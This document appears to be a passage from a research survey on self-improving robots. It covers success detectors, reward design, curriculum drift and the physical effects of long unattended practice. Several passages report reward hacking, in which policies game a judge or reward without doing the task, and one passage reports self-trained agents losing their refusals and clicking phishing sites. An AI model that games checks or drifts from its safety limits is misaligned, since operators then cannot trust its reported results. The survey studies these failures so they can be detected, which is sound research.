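The full SOAR dataset has 10,018 episodes marked as successes. At the same precision, about 6,300 would be real successes and 3,700 would be failures. But the hand-labelled episodes can't be typical, because CogVLM marked 57% of them as successes and only 33% of the whole dataset. If it had accepted a third of failures throughout, it would have marked about 10,000 successes even if the robots had failed every time, so it must have accepted failures less often in the rest of the dataset. The number of wrong success labels depends on how often the robots really succeeded. About 7,000 are wrong if the robots succeeded in 10% of attempts, and about 2,400 if they succeeded in 25%.

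A detector's precision always depends on the success rate. Suppose a detector recognises every success and accepts a third of failures:

| Real success rate | Share of marked successes that are real |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 36% | 63% |
| 80% | 92% |

Robots can gain the most from practising tasks they are bad at, but success labels are least reliable on those tasks. If a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, its detector can accept at most about one failure in 170 for 90% of the marked successes to be real.

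### Why SOAR could tolerate wrong labels

SOAR's policy receives only a generated picture of how the scene should look, not the instruction. In training, the goal picture for a self-collected episode is a frame from up to 12 steps (about 2.4 seconds) later in the same recording, so the policy learns to reach states that the robot actually reached.

Suppose the robot reaches for a drawer handle, misses and stops against the cabinet, but CogVLM marks the drawer as open. SOAR takes one frame from the reach and another from two seconds later, when the gripper is further to the right, and trains the policy to reproduce the movement between them. This training example is correct because the movement did lead from the first frame to the second. A policy trained on instructions would instead learn from the same recording that missing the handle is the right response to "open the drawer".

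Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy on six tasks. When the practice data came from all ten scenes instead of one, the average success rate of SOAR's policy rose from 58% to 65%, while that of the instruction-trained policy fell from 32% to 28%. This is consistent with label errors hurting the instruction-trained policy, but they may not be the main reason it did worse, because it also had trouble connecting words to unfamiliar objects.

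Zhou and colleagues write that SOAR improves without using the success labels, but they still used those labels to choose training episodes, so failed attempts mislabeled as successes took up some of the training data. SOAR's protection against wrong labels also doesn't extend to a VLA, which takes the instruction directly. Engineers who retrain a VLA on episodes that a detector wrongly marked as successes will teach it the wrong response to the instruction.

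### Estimating how many steps remain

A detector can also estimate how far the robot is from finishing. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on recordings of robot tasks to predict the robot's next action and, separately, the number of time steps left until the goal. People chose the tasks, but the same estimate could in principle be used to judge success on tasks the robot proposes itself.

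The estimate provides both a success test and a reward, the number that reinforcement learning tries to increase. If *d* is the predicted number of steps remaining, then

reward = *d* before the action − *d* after the action

and the attempt counts as a success once *d* falls to a very small threshold. If the estimate drops from 40 steps to 37, the robot earns 3. If it then drops the peg it is holding and the estimate jumps to 60, it loses 23. Moving the peg closer and pulling it back again earns almost nothing overall.

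In one simulated recording, the estimate rose when the robot dropped a peg and stayed high when it picked the peg up at an angle that wouldn't fit the socket. In another, the prediction changed as soon as a socket began to slip, though the slip was barely visible to one wrist camera and invisible to the other cameras. The threshold test was also much more reliable than training the model to answer yes or no.

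Ghasemipour and colleagues used one copy of the model as the policy and a second, which they never updated, as the judge. This let one person supervise three or four real robots as they pushed blocks around a table. The person stepped in when a block fell off or when the blocks on a table had not been shuffled for five minutes. With this judge, robots also improved at pushing a plastic banana, which did not appear in the robot recordings. This required general pretraining on images and text. A judge with the same design but no pretraining produced little improvement when demonstrations were scarce.

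The method can't measure what the cameras don't show. In the simulated peg task, no camera could show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the team had the simulator add a bonus to the reward when it did. A real robot would need another sensor. The estimate can also be wrong in situations the demonstrations never covered, such as an unusual failure with no recorded recovery. Self-proposed tasks make this more likely, since a new task may not resemble any of the demonstrations.

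### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the reward as a short program. For putting a sponge in a bowl, with distances in metres, it might write:

```
reward = -distance(gripper, sponge)
if holding(sponge):
    reward += 1 - distance(sponge, bowl)
if inside(sponge, bowl) and gripper_is_open:
    reward += 10
    end the attempt
```

The first line rewards moving the gripper towards the sponge, the next two reward moving the sponge towards the bowl, and the last part adds a bonus for finishing.

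The best-known system of this kind is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues released in 2023. A language model writes code for a reward, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the code using statistics from the training. Xiao, Xie and colleagues explain in *ENPIRE* (2026) that this works because the simulator can run thousands of attempts a minute. DrEureka (2024) prepared policies for real robots. Its language model also chose how widely the simulator should vary physical conditions, so that the policy would cope with differences between simulation and reality. All the revision still took place in simulation, before the policy was transferred to the real robot.

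Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that such rewards are impractical for general learning on real robots. Getting the intended behaviour from a handwritten formula is hard, particularly for delicate manipulation, and each correction requires another round of training. A simulator can supply the exact distance from the sponge to the bowl, but a real robot has to measure it. The code was also meant to judge success, but checking whether the reward worked requires a separate, reliable success test.

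Later systems give the model less freedom. *Reflection-Based Task Adaptation for Self-Improving VLA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a library of ready-made reward components, such as "approach", "avoid", "align" and "is inside". A vision-language model watches videos of recent failures, identifies the likely cause and selects components that would correct it. It can add their scores, make one component depend on another, or count only the higher of two scores. Using ready-made components prevents many coding errors, but they still need measurements of where things are. The system adds the resulting score to a separate reward for completing the task.

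### When the reward rises and the task fails

The sponge program rewards the robot more for holding the sponge near the bowl than for dropping it in. Holding it 10 cm away earns 0.9 per step, or 90 over 100 steps, while dropping it in earns about 10 and ends the attempt. Reinforcement learning would therefore teach the robot to hover beside the bowl. This is reward hacking, in which a policy finds a way to score well without doing the task. Rewarding the change in distance instead of the distance itself would remove this flaw, though others might remain.

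A vision-language model is vulnerable to the same problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a simulated nut-assembly task using only such a model's judgments of success. The model often reported success before the nut was in place. The predicted reward rose steadily during training, but the policy never completed the task.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) found that this was the main way in which general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, failed as sources of reward. Policies learned behaviour that raised the predicted progress without solving the task. The failures of SOLE-R1, a model built for judging robots, were more often of a less harmful kind, in which its scores usually showed correctly that the task wasn't done but were too flat or noisy to learn from. All the models tended to give moderate scores when an object was merely close to the right place or lined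 up with it, which would reward hovering, as the sponge program does.

The steps-to-go method may have a milder version of this problem. Ghasemipour and colleagues saw success rates fall when they continued training after the rates had peaked. They suspect the policy over-optimised the reward but haven't established the cause.

SOAR's policy was less likely to learn movements that fooled the success detector, CogVLM, because it only copied episodes the detector had accepted and its training didn't search for movements that would get a false pass. Li and colleagues combine the two approaches. They train on the synthesised reward and also imitate the best of the robot's successful attempts, which helps only if the system can tell which attempts succeeded.

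### ENPIRE: a separate test for each task

In ENPIRE, released in June 2026, Xiao and colleagues had coding agents build a test for each task, with human help, before practice began. ENPIRE ran on eight stations with two arms each. People chose the tasks, which included pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, inserting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard and cutting the tail off a zip tie.

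For each task, a person records a few minutes of successes and failures and specifies how accurate and fast the success test must be. A coding agent then writes a program for this test, scores its output against the recordings and revises it. The agent may study the program's mistakes, but it may not train on the held-out examples or change how the score is calculated. People also assess the results.

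To check whether a zip tie is fastened, the agent's program crops the images, outlines the strap and the head with an image-segmentation model, and tests whether one passes through the other. It uses two cameras because a strap lying behind the head could look fastened from one side. The check takes less than 150 milliseconds. For the pins, the agent combines the camera images with the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force on it. A pin resting on top of its hole might look correct from above, but the gripper would be too high.

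The agents also write the reset routines. For the graphics card, the program finds the motherboard and the slot, grips the card, uses the motor's torque to check its grip, pulls the card out and carries it back to a starting position. Resets put the robot just before the hardest part of a task, so it spends more time practising that part. Limits on movement and grip force let the arms run unattended, and an attempt fails automatically if an arm leaves its permitted area.

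Once the test and the reset are finished, the agents can call them but can't edit them. This prevents the easiest way to cheat, rewriting the test. In the second stage, each agent edits the training code for its own robot, runs experiments, reads the logs and tries again. It can use reinforcement learning, imitate recorded attempts or write a control program directly. Agents at different stations share code and often copy what works at other stations.

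For pin insertion, the target was 50 successes in a row. One robot took more than an hour and a half to reach a near-perfect success rate, while a team of eight took about 40 minutes. The team used disproportionately more computing, and each robot spent more of its time idle while its agent read the others' work. Working with real robots was also much harder than working in simulation. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 all solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but only one solved it with a real robot.

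ENPIRE's headline success rate of 99% allows up to eight retries. A robot that succeeded on 40% of independent tries would reach the same figure. ENPIRE's tries aren't independent, because the robot responds to what went wrong, and recovering from a mistake is a useful skill. But the figure is not comparable with SOAR's results, which are from single attempts. The same automated test also seems to have supplied both ENPIRE's training signal and its reported success rates, so any flaw in the test would inflate both. The published description of the zip-tie test gives its speed but not its error rate.

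ENPIRE still provides the strongest argument here for checking the detector before relying on it, but this is difficult to do for tasks the robot proposes itself. AutoRT produced more than 6,650 instructions, and writing tests for them at ten minutes of human work each would take over 1,100 hours. An agent could reuse the zip-tie program for other zip ties, or adapt the pin test to other pegs and holes, but a robot that proposes fluffing a pillow needs a new test and someone to confirm that it works.

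### Detectors since SOAR

For open-ended tasks, a general-purpose detector is therefore still the practical choice. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) built a new detector and compared it with leading commercial models. Both report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector labels correctly. Guessing scores 50%, and CogVLM scores about 84%, calculated from the figures above.

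| Detector | What it received | Test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | Last image | 546 SOAR episodes | About 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Mostly full videos | Average of 13 *FailBench* collections | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four frames | 268 attempts with SO-101 arms | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four frames | 459 attempts from eight other settings | 77.8% |
| RoboJev | Ten frames and other cameras' final views | The same 268 SO-101 attempts | 95.2% |
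| RoboJev | Ten frames and any other final views | The same 459 attempts | 78.2% |

CogVLM is the oldest model in the table and almost certainly the weakest, but its score is high because most of SOAR's tasks were easy to judge. For example, an overhead picture usually shows whether a carrot is on a plate. Assembly work is harder to judge because success depends on whether two small parts have really joined. Gemini 3 Flash, the best detector in *FailBench*, scored 90% on one collection of everyday tasks but only 60% on assembly work, and no other detector did better there.

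The other recordings are probably harder to judge than those from the SO-101 arms, because GPT-6 Astra scored 15.5 points lower on them even though Chen had not trained it on the SO-101 recordings. RoboJev, which Chen trained partly on the SO-101 recordings, scored 17 points lower, and that training could explain some of its drop. Scores for another detector, Robometer-4B, also varied with the test. A common measure is the chance that a detector ranks a random success above a random failure. Robometer-4B scored 0.930 on this measure in *TOPReward* (2026), which used 279 attempts with low-cost arms, and 0.777 on Chen's SO-101 attempts.

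SOAR's reliance on the last image now looks like a mistake for all but the simplest tasks. On the 459 attempts from other settings, RoboJev's ranking score was 0.890 with ten frames and 0.776 with final frames alone. Even ten frames can miss a brief spill or touch, and sometimes the full video doesn't show whether the robot succeeded. A person who labelled 200 videos for Chen couldn't tell in 65 of them. A detector limited to yes or no will give unreliable labels in such cases, so a practising robot should be able to mark an attempt as unclear and leave it out of training.

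Specialised training doesn't reliably improve failure detection. In *FailBench*, all five specialised robot-failure detectors scored below the general-purpose models they were based on. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, labelled almost everything a failure. It had scored 80.6% in its developers' own test, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures.

General-purpose models more often make the opposite error and judge a failed attempt a success. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in their test, and found that it tended to assume success unless it could prove failure. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl is empty in every later frame, but the model described the apple as clearly visible inside. The researchers read only a small share of the errors, so the pattern is plausible, but its frequency wasn't measured.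 *RoboReward* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave five out of five to an attempt that left a drawer shut and two out of five to an attempt that opened it.

Other fixes have brought small gains. Cropping each video to the area that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 77.3% to 79.7%, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone, but cost about three times as much. More reasoning may not help, since Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones. Task wording also causes errors. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) documents reward models that give the same recording contradictory scores when the instruction is paraphrased, which is a problem for systems such as PlayWorld that deliberately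 vary their wording.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to judging success. RoboJev takes about a quarter of a second to judge an attempt and costs roughly $0.19 per thousand attempts. At that rate, judging all 30,582 SOAR episodes would cost about $6, not counting video preparation and serving.

### One model in every role

SOAR used CogVLM both to determine which tasks were possible and to judge the results, so one misreading could affect both steps. For example, if CogVLM misses a green block that is already in the bowl, it classifies the task of putting the block there as unfinished. If the arm then moves without touching anything and CogVLM detects the block in the final image, the system records a success that the robot did not cause.

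A consistent error is worse because every step repeats it, so nothing inside the loop reveals it. If a model mistakes a blue plate for a bowl, it will propose putting the mushroom in the blue bowl, accept the mushroom on the plate as a success, and supply the recording as a good example. The recorded success rate will also be wrong, and rules such as RATs' use that rate to choose the next task.

Updating the judge along with the policy would add another risk, because a judge trained on its own verdicts could become more lenient. Ghasemipour and colleagues avoided this by keeping their judge fixed. A fixed judge still makes errors, though, and a policy trained against it for long enough may learn to exploit them.

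Using a different model as the judge helps only partly. In *FailBench*, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B shared 27% of the errors that either one made, compared with about 14% if their errors were unrelated. A model trained on another's verdicts can also learn its mistakes. Chen took about a fifth of RoboJev's training episodes from recordings that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had labelled, keeping only those on which the two agreed. This filter removes many labelling errors, but not those that both models make.

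A measurement that doesn't come from a vision-language model, such as the gripper height in ENPIRE's pin test, is a better check where one is available. For other tasks, people can review a sample. Checking 300 randomly chosen episodes marked as successes would show the detector's precision to within about six percentage points. If each episode lasts 20 seconds, as in SOAR, this would take less than two hours. The sample should include enough episodes of the rarely successful tasks, because average precision can be high even when nearly every marked success on one task is false.

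## How curricula become trivial, repetitive or risky

A robot's results affect what it practises next, because the system uses them to retrain the policy, fill a memory or choose another task. A small bias can therefore grow over many rounds. The robot may end up practising tasks too easy to teach it anything, repeating the same few tasks, or moving towards tasks the rules were meant to prevent.

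Robot researchers have published little about how curricula change over long runs. More evidence comes from language-model self-play, in which a model writes problems, often in mathematics or programming, and the same model or a copy tries to solve them. Self-play is only an analogy for the robot systems because it usually trains the proposer, so the kinds of problems proposed can shift with every update. AutoRT, SOAR, IVE and RATs all kept their proposers' weights fixed, so their curricula could change only through changes in the prompt, memory, policy or room.

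### Trivial tasks

When AutoRT's language model had no human command to follow, it suggested picking up a glass and putting it back down, and adjusting the position of a plant. Both tasks are safe and feasible, so screening on those criteria would not reject them.

Giving the model a command helped, but perhaps less than the relevance scores suggest. Ahn and colleagues list five tasks the model proposed when given the command "collect gardening tasks". Three of them are moving a plant into better light, rearranging the plants to look nicer, and moving a bottle so that it can't fall on a plant. The command gave each task a purpose, but a policy learns from the arm's movement, and the arm would still be moving an object across a table.

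The task of putting a glass back where it was can also produce a false success. A detector that checks only the last image for a glass on the table would report success even if the arm had never moved. A system that trains on its successes would then learn from an attempt in which the robot did nothing.

Training only on successes favours easy tasks even when every task is worthwhile. Suppose a robot tries to close a drawer 100 times and succeeds 90 times, and tries to fold a cloth 100 times and succeeds 10 times. Then 90 of the 100 successful episodes will be of drawer closing. SOAR's rule of choosing the least-tried task would balance the attempts, but not the training data. Limiting the number of successes kept for each task would help balance the data.

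Another remedy is to reward the proposer for difficulty. According to *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), this idea was first proposed for robot manipulation, in a 2021 method that rewarded a proposer whenever a second agent failed its task. Taken alone, that reward is highest for impossible tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed this incentive. Their model writes programming problems and attempts each one several times, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the success rate, except that problems the model always or never solves earn nothing. With eight attempts, the rewards would be:

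| Problems solved out of eight attempts | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters only on programming problems it had set itself, and its scores on mathematics tests rose by an average of 10.9 points. They could check its answers by running the code. The reward for proposing a task is highest when the solver barely manages it. This would be riskier on a robot, because one false success from a detector could make an impossible task look like the most valuable one.

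Rewarding medium difficulty doesn't always prevent triviality either. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Zero, a system that rewards its proposer most when the solver's answers to a mathematics problem are evenly split. With the smaller of two models, the solver's average score on new problems rose from 0.50 in the first round to 0.86 in the second, exceeding the 0.7 cutoff above which the system discards problems as too easy. With the larger model, five rounds of practice raised the average score on six mathematics tests only from 38.9% to 39.4%.

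R-Zero had no outside check on whether a problem was hard or just badly written. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that without an observable measure of success, proposed tasks may swing between trivial and far too difficult. Tidying a kitchen counter is closer to this situation than to programming, because nobody can run a program to confirm that a robot has done it.

One promising remedy is to tie the proposals to tasks people want done. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a third role, the Guide, which scores each proposed problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to an unsolved target problem. After 200 rounds of practice at proving theorems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model that had four tries at each. For a robot, people could list household jobs it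 can't yet do, and a model could check whether each proposed task is a step towards one of them.

ProactiveVLA has a simpler safeguard. It requires every first-level goal to include a change that a camera can confirm, which would rule out lifting a glass and returning it to the same spot.

### Repetitive tasks

A language model that receives nearly the same prompt twice is likely to give similar answers. AutoRT's proposer had no list of earlier tasks, so it could easily suggest the same ones at the same desk a week later.

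IVE provides the most direct evidence that memory helps. Without its record of earlier arrangements, the robot found 22% fewer distinct arrangements. Removing the verifier made only a slight difference, though Lee and colleagues call the verifier essential. A version that chose its moves at random found fewer than half as many arrangements as the full system.

In simulation, people controlling the robot kept up with IVE for about the first 50 moves and then fell behind. Lee and colleagues think the people were forgetting which arrangements they had already made. On the real table, though, an expert did slightly better than IVE.

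But a memory only prevents the kinds of repetition it is designed to recognise. RATs gave its proposer a record of the last ten attempts and instructions to vary them and never repeat the same action on the same object. Zhang and colleagues publish only one record of this process in full. In it, six of the ten attempts were lifts (a lever, a sandal, a button, a tube of toothpaste, a clothes iron and a videocassette), two were pulls and two were closing drawers, and the system then chose to lift a tissue box.

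Over the whole run, pulling and lifting were the most common tasks, although the objects came from more than 30 categories. Repeating a task with different objects can expose different problems. The gripper closed above the toothpaste because the tube was thin, while the videocassette attempt failed because the program aimed below the table surface. However, a robot that has lifted six objects and never wiped anything still has an obvious gap in its practice.

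Variety alone doesn't make practice tasks useful. Skills from random play raised a simple test agent's success rate only from 23.2% to 24.7%, far less than skills from the RATs proposer did. Zhang and colleagues also gave the agent without play skills about 50% more turns per task, to match the computation used for play, and it reached 26.0%. Random play was therefore no better than giving the agent more turns, assuming both took about the same amount of computation.

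The results were less consistent on a second set of simulated tasks, where the team didn't test random play. With skills from the RATs proposer, the simple agent succeeded more often at closing things (62%, up from 36%) but less often at picking up objects (14%, down from 23%). The full RATs system's success rate at picking up objects also fell, from 45% to 37%. Either drop could be chance, but lifting was one of the things RATs had practised most. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a saved skill can hurt performance when it doesn't fit the new task. In 400 test trials, the full system never used 13 of its 27 learned skills.

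A robot can also get stuck practising a single task that people have given it. Tian and colleagues point out that practice at placing objects on a clear surface teaches a robot little about what to do when something is in the way. ProactiveVLA averaged 76.4% on their main simulated benchmark, against 72.1% for Harness VLA, which practises only the given task. Its lead was largest on a set of tasks with changed goals (88% against 75%), but it did worse on a set of longer tasks with changed instructions (44% against 52%). Exploring can reduce performance when the budget is small.

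Self-play research suggests two reasons why a system can fail to detect that its problems are repetitive. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that enforcing variety only within the current batch lets old problems return in later ones, and that problems worded differently can still test the same skill. R-Zero, which penalised similar wording within a batch, had both weaknesses. Dineen and colleagues found that its proposer still settled on a narrow set of question types by the second round, while measures based on wording stayed flat throughout.

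To fix this, they blocked a random selection of words and word fragments each time the proposer wrote a batch, so that it couldn't settle into fixed phrases. Blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the larger model's average from 39.4% to 43.8%. The smaller model got worse at 25% and improved by only a point at 15%. A robot system could similarly hide random objects or verbs from its proposer. AutoRT got much the same effect by changing the toys and soda cans daily, without modifying the model.

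A proposer may also eventually run out of useful tasks to propose. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the output of programs it had written. Late in training, fewer than 1% of its proposals still qualified as training data. Loosening the filter on invalid programs didn't help, and the researchers suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. For a robot, these could involve new objects or come from people's requests.

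### Risky tasks

Asking for different tasks to avoid dull or repeated ones can push proposals towards the edge of what the rules allow. Suppose a counter holds a sponge, a bowl, a mug and a kettle. The proposer will probably start with wiping and stacking. If the memory rules those tasks out and the prompt still requires something new, pouring from the kettle becomes more likely. This can happen even if the model has no bias towards dangerous tasks, because the ordinary safe ones get used up first.

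Lifting the clothes iron in RATs is a mild example of a risky task. The task was new and harmless in a simulator, but AutoRT's constitution would have forbidden it because an iron is electrical.

In a small pilot study by Ahn and colleagues, the robot announced a diversity score after each episode, measuring how much the episode differed from earlier ones, and the supervisor rearranged the scene to raise the score. The scenes soon included crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects on top of chairs. The team regarded this as a benefit and didn't measure safety, but the study shows that a demand for novelty can quickly produce a cluttered, unusual room, even when a person makes the changes.

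The strongest evidence from robots comes from AutoRT, where all 14 screening errors in ordinary scenes involved tasks meant for teleoperation. Ahn and colleagues attribute these errors to the demand for diversity in the teleoperation prompt. The prompt asked for complex, dexterous motions such as inserting a key into a lock.

How surprising the pattern is depends on how many of the 31 unsuitable tasks came from the teleoperation prompt, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose screening was equally good for every prompt. If half of the unsuitable tasks came from this prompt, the chance of all 14 errors falling there would be well under one in a thousand. If 90% did, it would be about one in seven. In that case, the pattern would mostly show that this prompt produced nearly all the unsuitable tasks, and the screener may have judged them as well as it judged the others.

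Even if the cluster is real, the request for complexity is only one possible cause. The other two prompts limited the model to picking or to seven simple patterns, so it had little room to propose anything strange. The screening prompt also described teleoperation as a mode that "asks a human for help", which makes it a natural category for tasks the robot can't do alone. "Unsuitable" also includes tasks that are infeasible but not dangerous, so some of the 14 may have been safe tasks that needed two hands.

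A better test would use the same scenes and teleoperation prompt, with and without the request for complex tasks. AutoRT's second test, in hazardous scenes, can't isolate the effect of that request because both of its ordinary prompts included it. The sample is therefore good evidence that the teleoperation prompt needed closer supervision, but only weak evidence that the demand for diversity was the reason.

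Self-play research provides clearer evidence that safety can decline during self-directed training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models trained with the Absolute Zero method and found that all had become less safe. They also repeated the training on two models for 200 steps, checked responses to harmful requests every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. In another test, an agent that learned to use a computer from a self-generated curriculum stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

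In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, the model's weights stayed fixed, as they do in most of the robot systems. A programming agent summarised strategies from its past work and read them before new tasks, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. RATs and ProactiveVLA also give a fixed model lessons from its own experience, so a similar effect is possible. But Shao and colleagues measured how models responded to harmful requests from other people, not whether the tasks the models proposed for themselves became more dangerous.

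Strict screening is probably the best protection against this kind of decline, and the experiments by Pu and colleagues support it, though in a very different setting. Their filter accepted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter on, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. With it off, accuracy fell below 1%, whichever reward the team used. They then let through a fixed share of invalid programs:

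| Invalid programs admitted | Accuracy on the practised task | What other measures showed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% | Small gap between the model's reward and its real accuracy in training |
| 5% | 66.8% | That gap nearly tripled |
| 20% | 65.1% | Average over a wider set of tests still above its starting level |
| 40% | 0.4% | The same average still slightly above its starting level |

AutoRT's screening admitted 45% of unsuitable tasks in ordinary scenes, which would be well within the dangerous range here. The comparison is loose, though, because AutoRT's models didn't train on their own proposals and the teleoperators rejected the 14 tasks before the robots tried them. A system that retrains its proposer, or fills a memory with whatever passes screening, would have less protection.

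A prompt could also ask for new objects and arrangements within a set of actions that people have already approved, instead of asking for creativity in general. The screener should use fixed rules and have no access to the proposer's memory, so that a bad lesson stored there can't weaken both proposal and screening.

### No long-term measurements of danger

None of the studies covered here shows whether a real robot system becomes less safe over months of operation. AutoRT ran for seven months, but its safety results come from single samples, with no comparison between early and late proposals.

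Such drift was also unlikely in AutoRT, because its proposer kept no history and the system chose among accepted tasks at random. Any change would have had to come from the building, the objects or people editing the prompts. SOAR couldn't invent more dangerous tasks because people had written its task list. RATs and ProactiveVLA built up experience that could have shifted their proposals, but they practised in simulation. IVE used a memory with a real arm, but the arm only moved objects around a single table.

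A useful test would run the proposer on the same scenes every month, with its current memory, and have people label the proposed tasks without knowing the date. Keeping the scenes fixed would separate changes in the proposer from changes in the room. To reliably detect a rise in unsuitable proposals from 12% to 18%, people would have to label about 550 tasks from each of the two months compared. At ten seconds per task, this would take about an hour and a half each month.

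### What to record

Detecting these problems requires a record of what the system considered and rejected, as well as the tasks it completed. The published RATs record is a good model because it includes the objects the robot could see and reach, the skills and recent attempts shown to the proposer, all five candidate tasks, their scores and the reason for the one veto. A real robot's log should also include the camera images, the exact prompt, the model version, the screener's reasons and any decision by a person to refuse or stop a task.

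| Failure | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Images before and after each attempt, recent success rate on that task, later use of anything learned | More attempts at tasks that nearly always succeed, or that leave the scene unchanged |
| Repetitive | The action, object and resulting change in a standard form, compared with the whole history | New wording keeps appearing, but new combinations of action, object and result don't |
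| Risky | The prompt used, the rule behind each rejection, human labels for a random sample of accepted and rejected tasks, emergency stops | Unsuitable tasks become more common among proposals or among accepted tasks |

The human labels are essential for detecting the third failure, because a falling rejection rate could mean either that the proposals are getting safer or that the screener is missing more of the dangerous ones. The log should also separate results by prompt and type of task, since combined figures can hide failures. AutoRT's overall figure of 93% acceptable tasks after screening did not show that every error came from one mode. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, an average over several tests still looked good after the model had almost completely lost the skill it was practising.

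## What long unattended practice does to the room

Changes in the room can also make a robot repeat itself, even if its task proposer hasn't changed. Every attempt moves something, and the next proposal starts from wherever things ended up. If a cup rolls under a cabinet, the robot can no longer practice any task that needs the cup.

### How small losses add up

Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of putting the object it handles out of reach for good. The chance that an object is still within reach after 200 attempts is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the robot will lose about 63% of the objects it handles 200 times.

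Tasks disappear faster than objects because many tasks need two objects. There are 90 ways to put one object on or beside another when ten are on the table, but only 12 when four are left.

At these odds, the robot loses an object every 200 attempts on average, which is a little over an hour at SOAR's pace of 20 seconds per attempt. A table that started with ten objects would be empty after about 11 hours, or roughly one night.

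A robot can reverse some changes more easily than others. It can clear a pile to reach the block at the bottom, or reopen a drawer it has shut. But it can't undo a juice spill, which also makes the table slippery for whatever the robot tries next.

### Tasks that undo each other

SOAR's pairs of opposite tasks let it run without resets, and after a failure the system chose a task that suited the new arrangement of objects. This kept the arm practicing as long as the objects stayed within reach.

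However, SOAR had no mechanism for restoring the table to its starting state. Every 20 steps, the image-editing model generated a new goal image from the current view. If the arm knocked a spoon aside on its way to a mushroom, the next goal image would normally show the spoon in its new place, and the policy would leave it there. Zhou and colleagues count this as an advantage because the robot can continue without restoring the scene, but it also lets accidental changes accumulate.

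The clear plastic barriers prevented the worst of these accidents by keeping objects on the table overnight. One small drawback was that the policy had to work with an unfamiliar view, because the robot's original training images contained no barriers. Objects could also still get stuck against the plastic, where a gripper may not fit around them.

A stuck object would have been a serious problem in SOAR's smallest scenes. One scene had only two tasks, putting a mushroom in a blue bowl and taking it out. If the mushroom got stuck outside the bowl, taking it out would be impossible and putting it in would pass the check every time, so the arm would keep trying to put it in until someone noticed. That scene produced 46 successful episodes, while the most productive scene produced 2,056. The published counts don't show whether the difference came from stuck objects, harder tasks or fewer hours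 of practice.

*Tether* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the pairs into a network. People chose the tasks so that each one, even if it failed, would leave the scene ready for another. For example, the robot can move a pineapple from the table to the shelf or into a bowl, and from either place to somewhere else. Before the robot can practise moving the pineapple from the shelf to the table, the pineapple has to be on the shelf, so a vision-language model plans the steps to get it there. The robot attempts the first step, and the model then plans again from the result.

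Tether also varies which human demonstration the robot adapts for each attempt. This makes the data more diverse and the robot less likely to get stuck repeating a failed movement that leaves the scene unchanged.

### Replacing and tidying

AutoRT relied on people. Supervisors "occasionally" reset a scene by hand, but Ahn and colleagues don't say how often. The team also swapped objects daily for variety, which limited the damage. If a toy fell behind a couch on Monday, the robots would have other toys on Tuesday. The robots could also drive away from a spoiled scene, unlike an arm bolted to a table.

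Autonomous collection takes human labour that the number of episodes doesn't measure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, argues that the cost of collection should include whatever resetting and supervision people still do.

IVE has a tool for clearing its workspace. The tool finds bare table in a depth image, shrinks that area to allow for the size of the object being moved, and excludes strips near the edge. It then places the object at a random point in the remaining area. The planner's instructions also warn against pushing objects already near the edge any closer to it.

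PlayWorld's rule of moving stray objects back towards the centre of the table serves a similar purpose, and Yin and colleagues say it helped make overnight runs possible. Both systems can tidy only what the gripper can still pick up, so they have to act early.

### Learning to undo and to ask for help

Reinforcement-learning researchers were working on this problem well before language models began proposing tasks. Most of their experiments reset the scene after every attempt, which takes no effort in a simulator but requires a person or a special mechanism on a real robot. EARL, a set of simulated tests that Archit Sharma and colleagues released in 2021, measures how well agents learn when resets are rare.

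One solution is to train two policies, one to do the task and one to undo it. Leave No Trace (2017) checks whether the second policy has returned the scene to its starting state and alerts a person if it hasn't. The later method MEDAL trains the second policy to return to any state seen in human demonstrations. The robot then starts some attempts close to the goal and others far away, so it practises easy and hard versions of the task.

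Much of this work assumed that the robot could always return to its starting states. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *When to Ask for Help*. They call a state reversible if it is in the same connected region as the starting states, and irreversible if it is outside that region and a person has to bring the robot back. Whether a state is reversible therefore depends on the robot. An arm fixed to a table can't retrieve a sponge from the floor, but a mobile robot may be able to.

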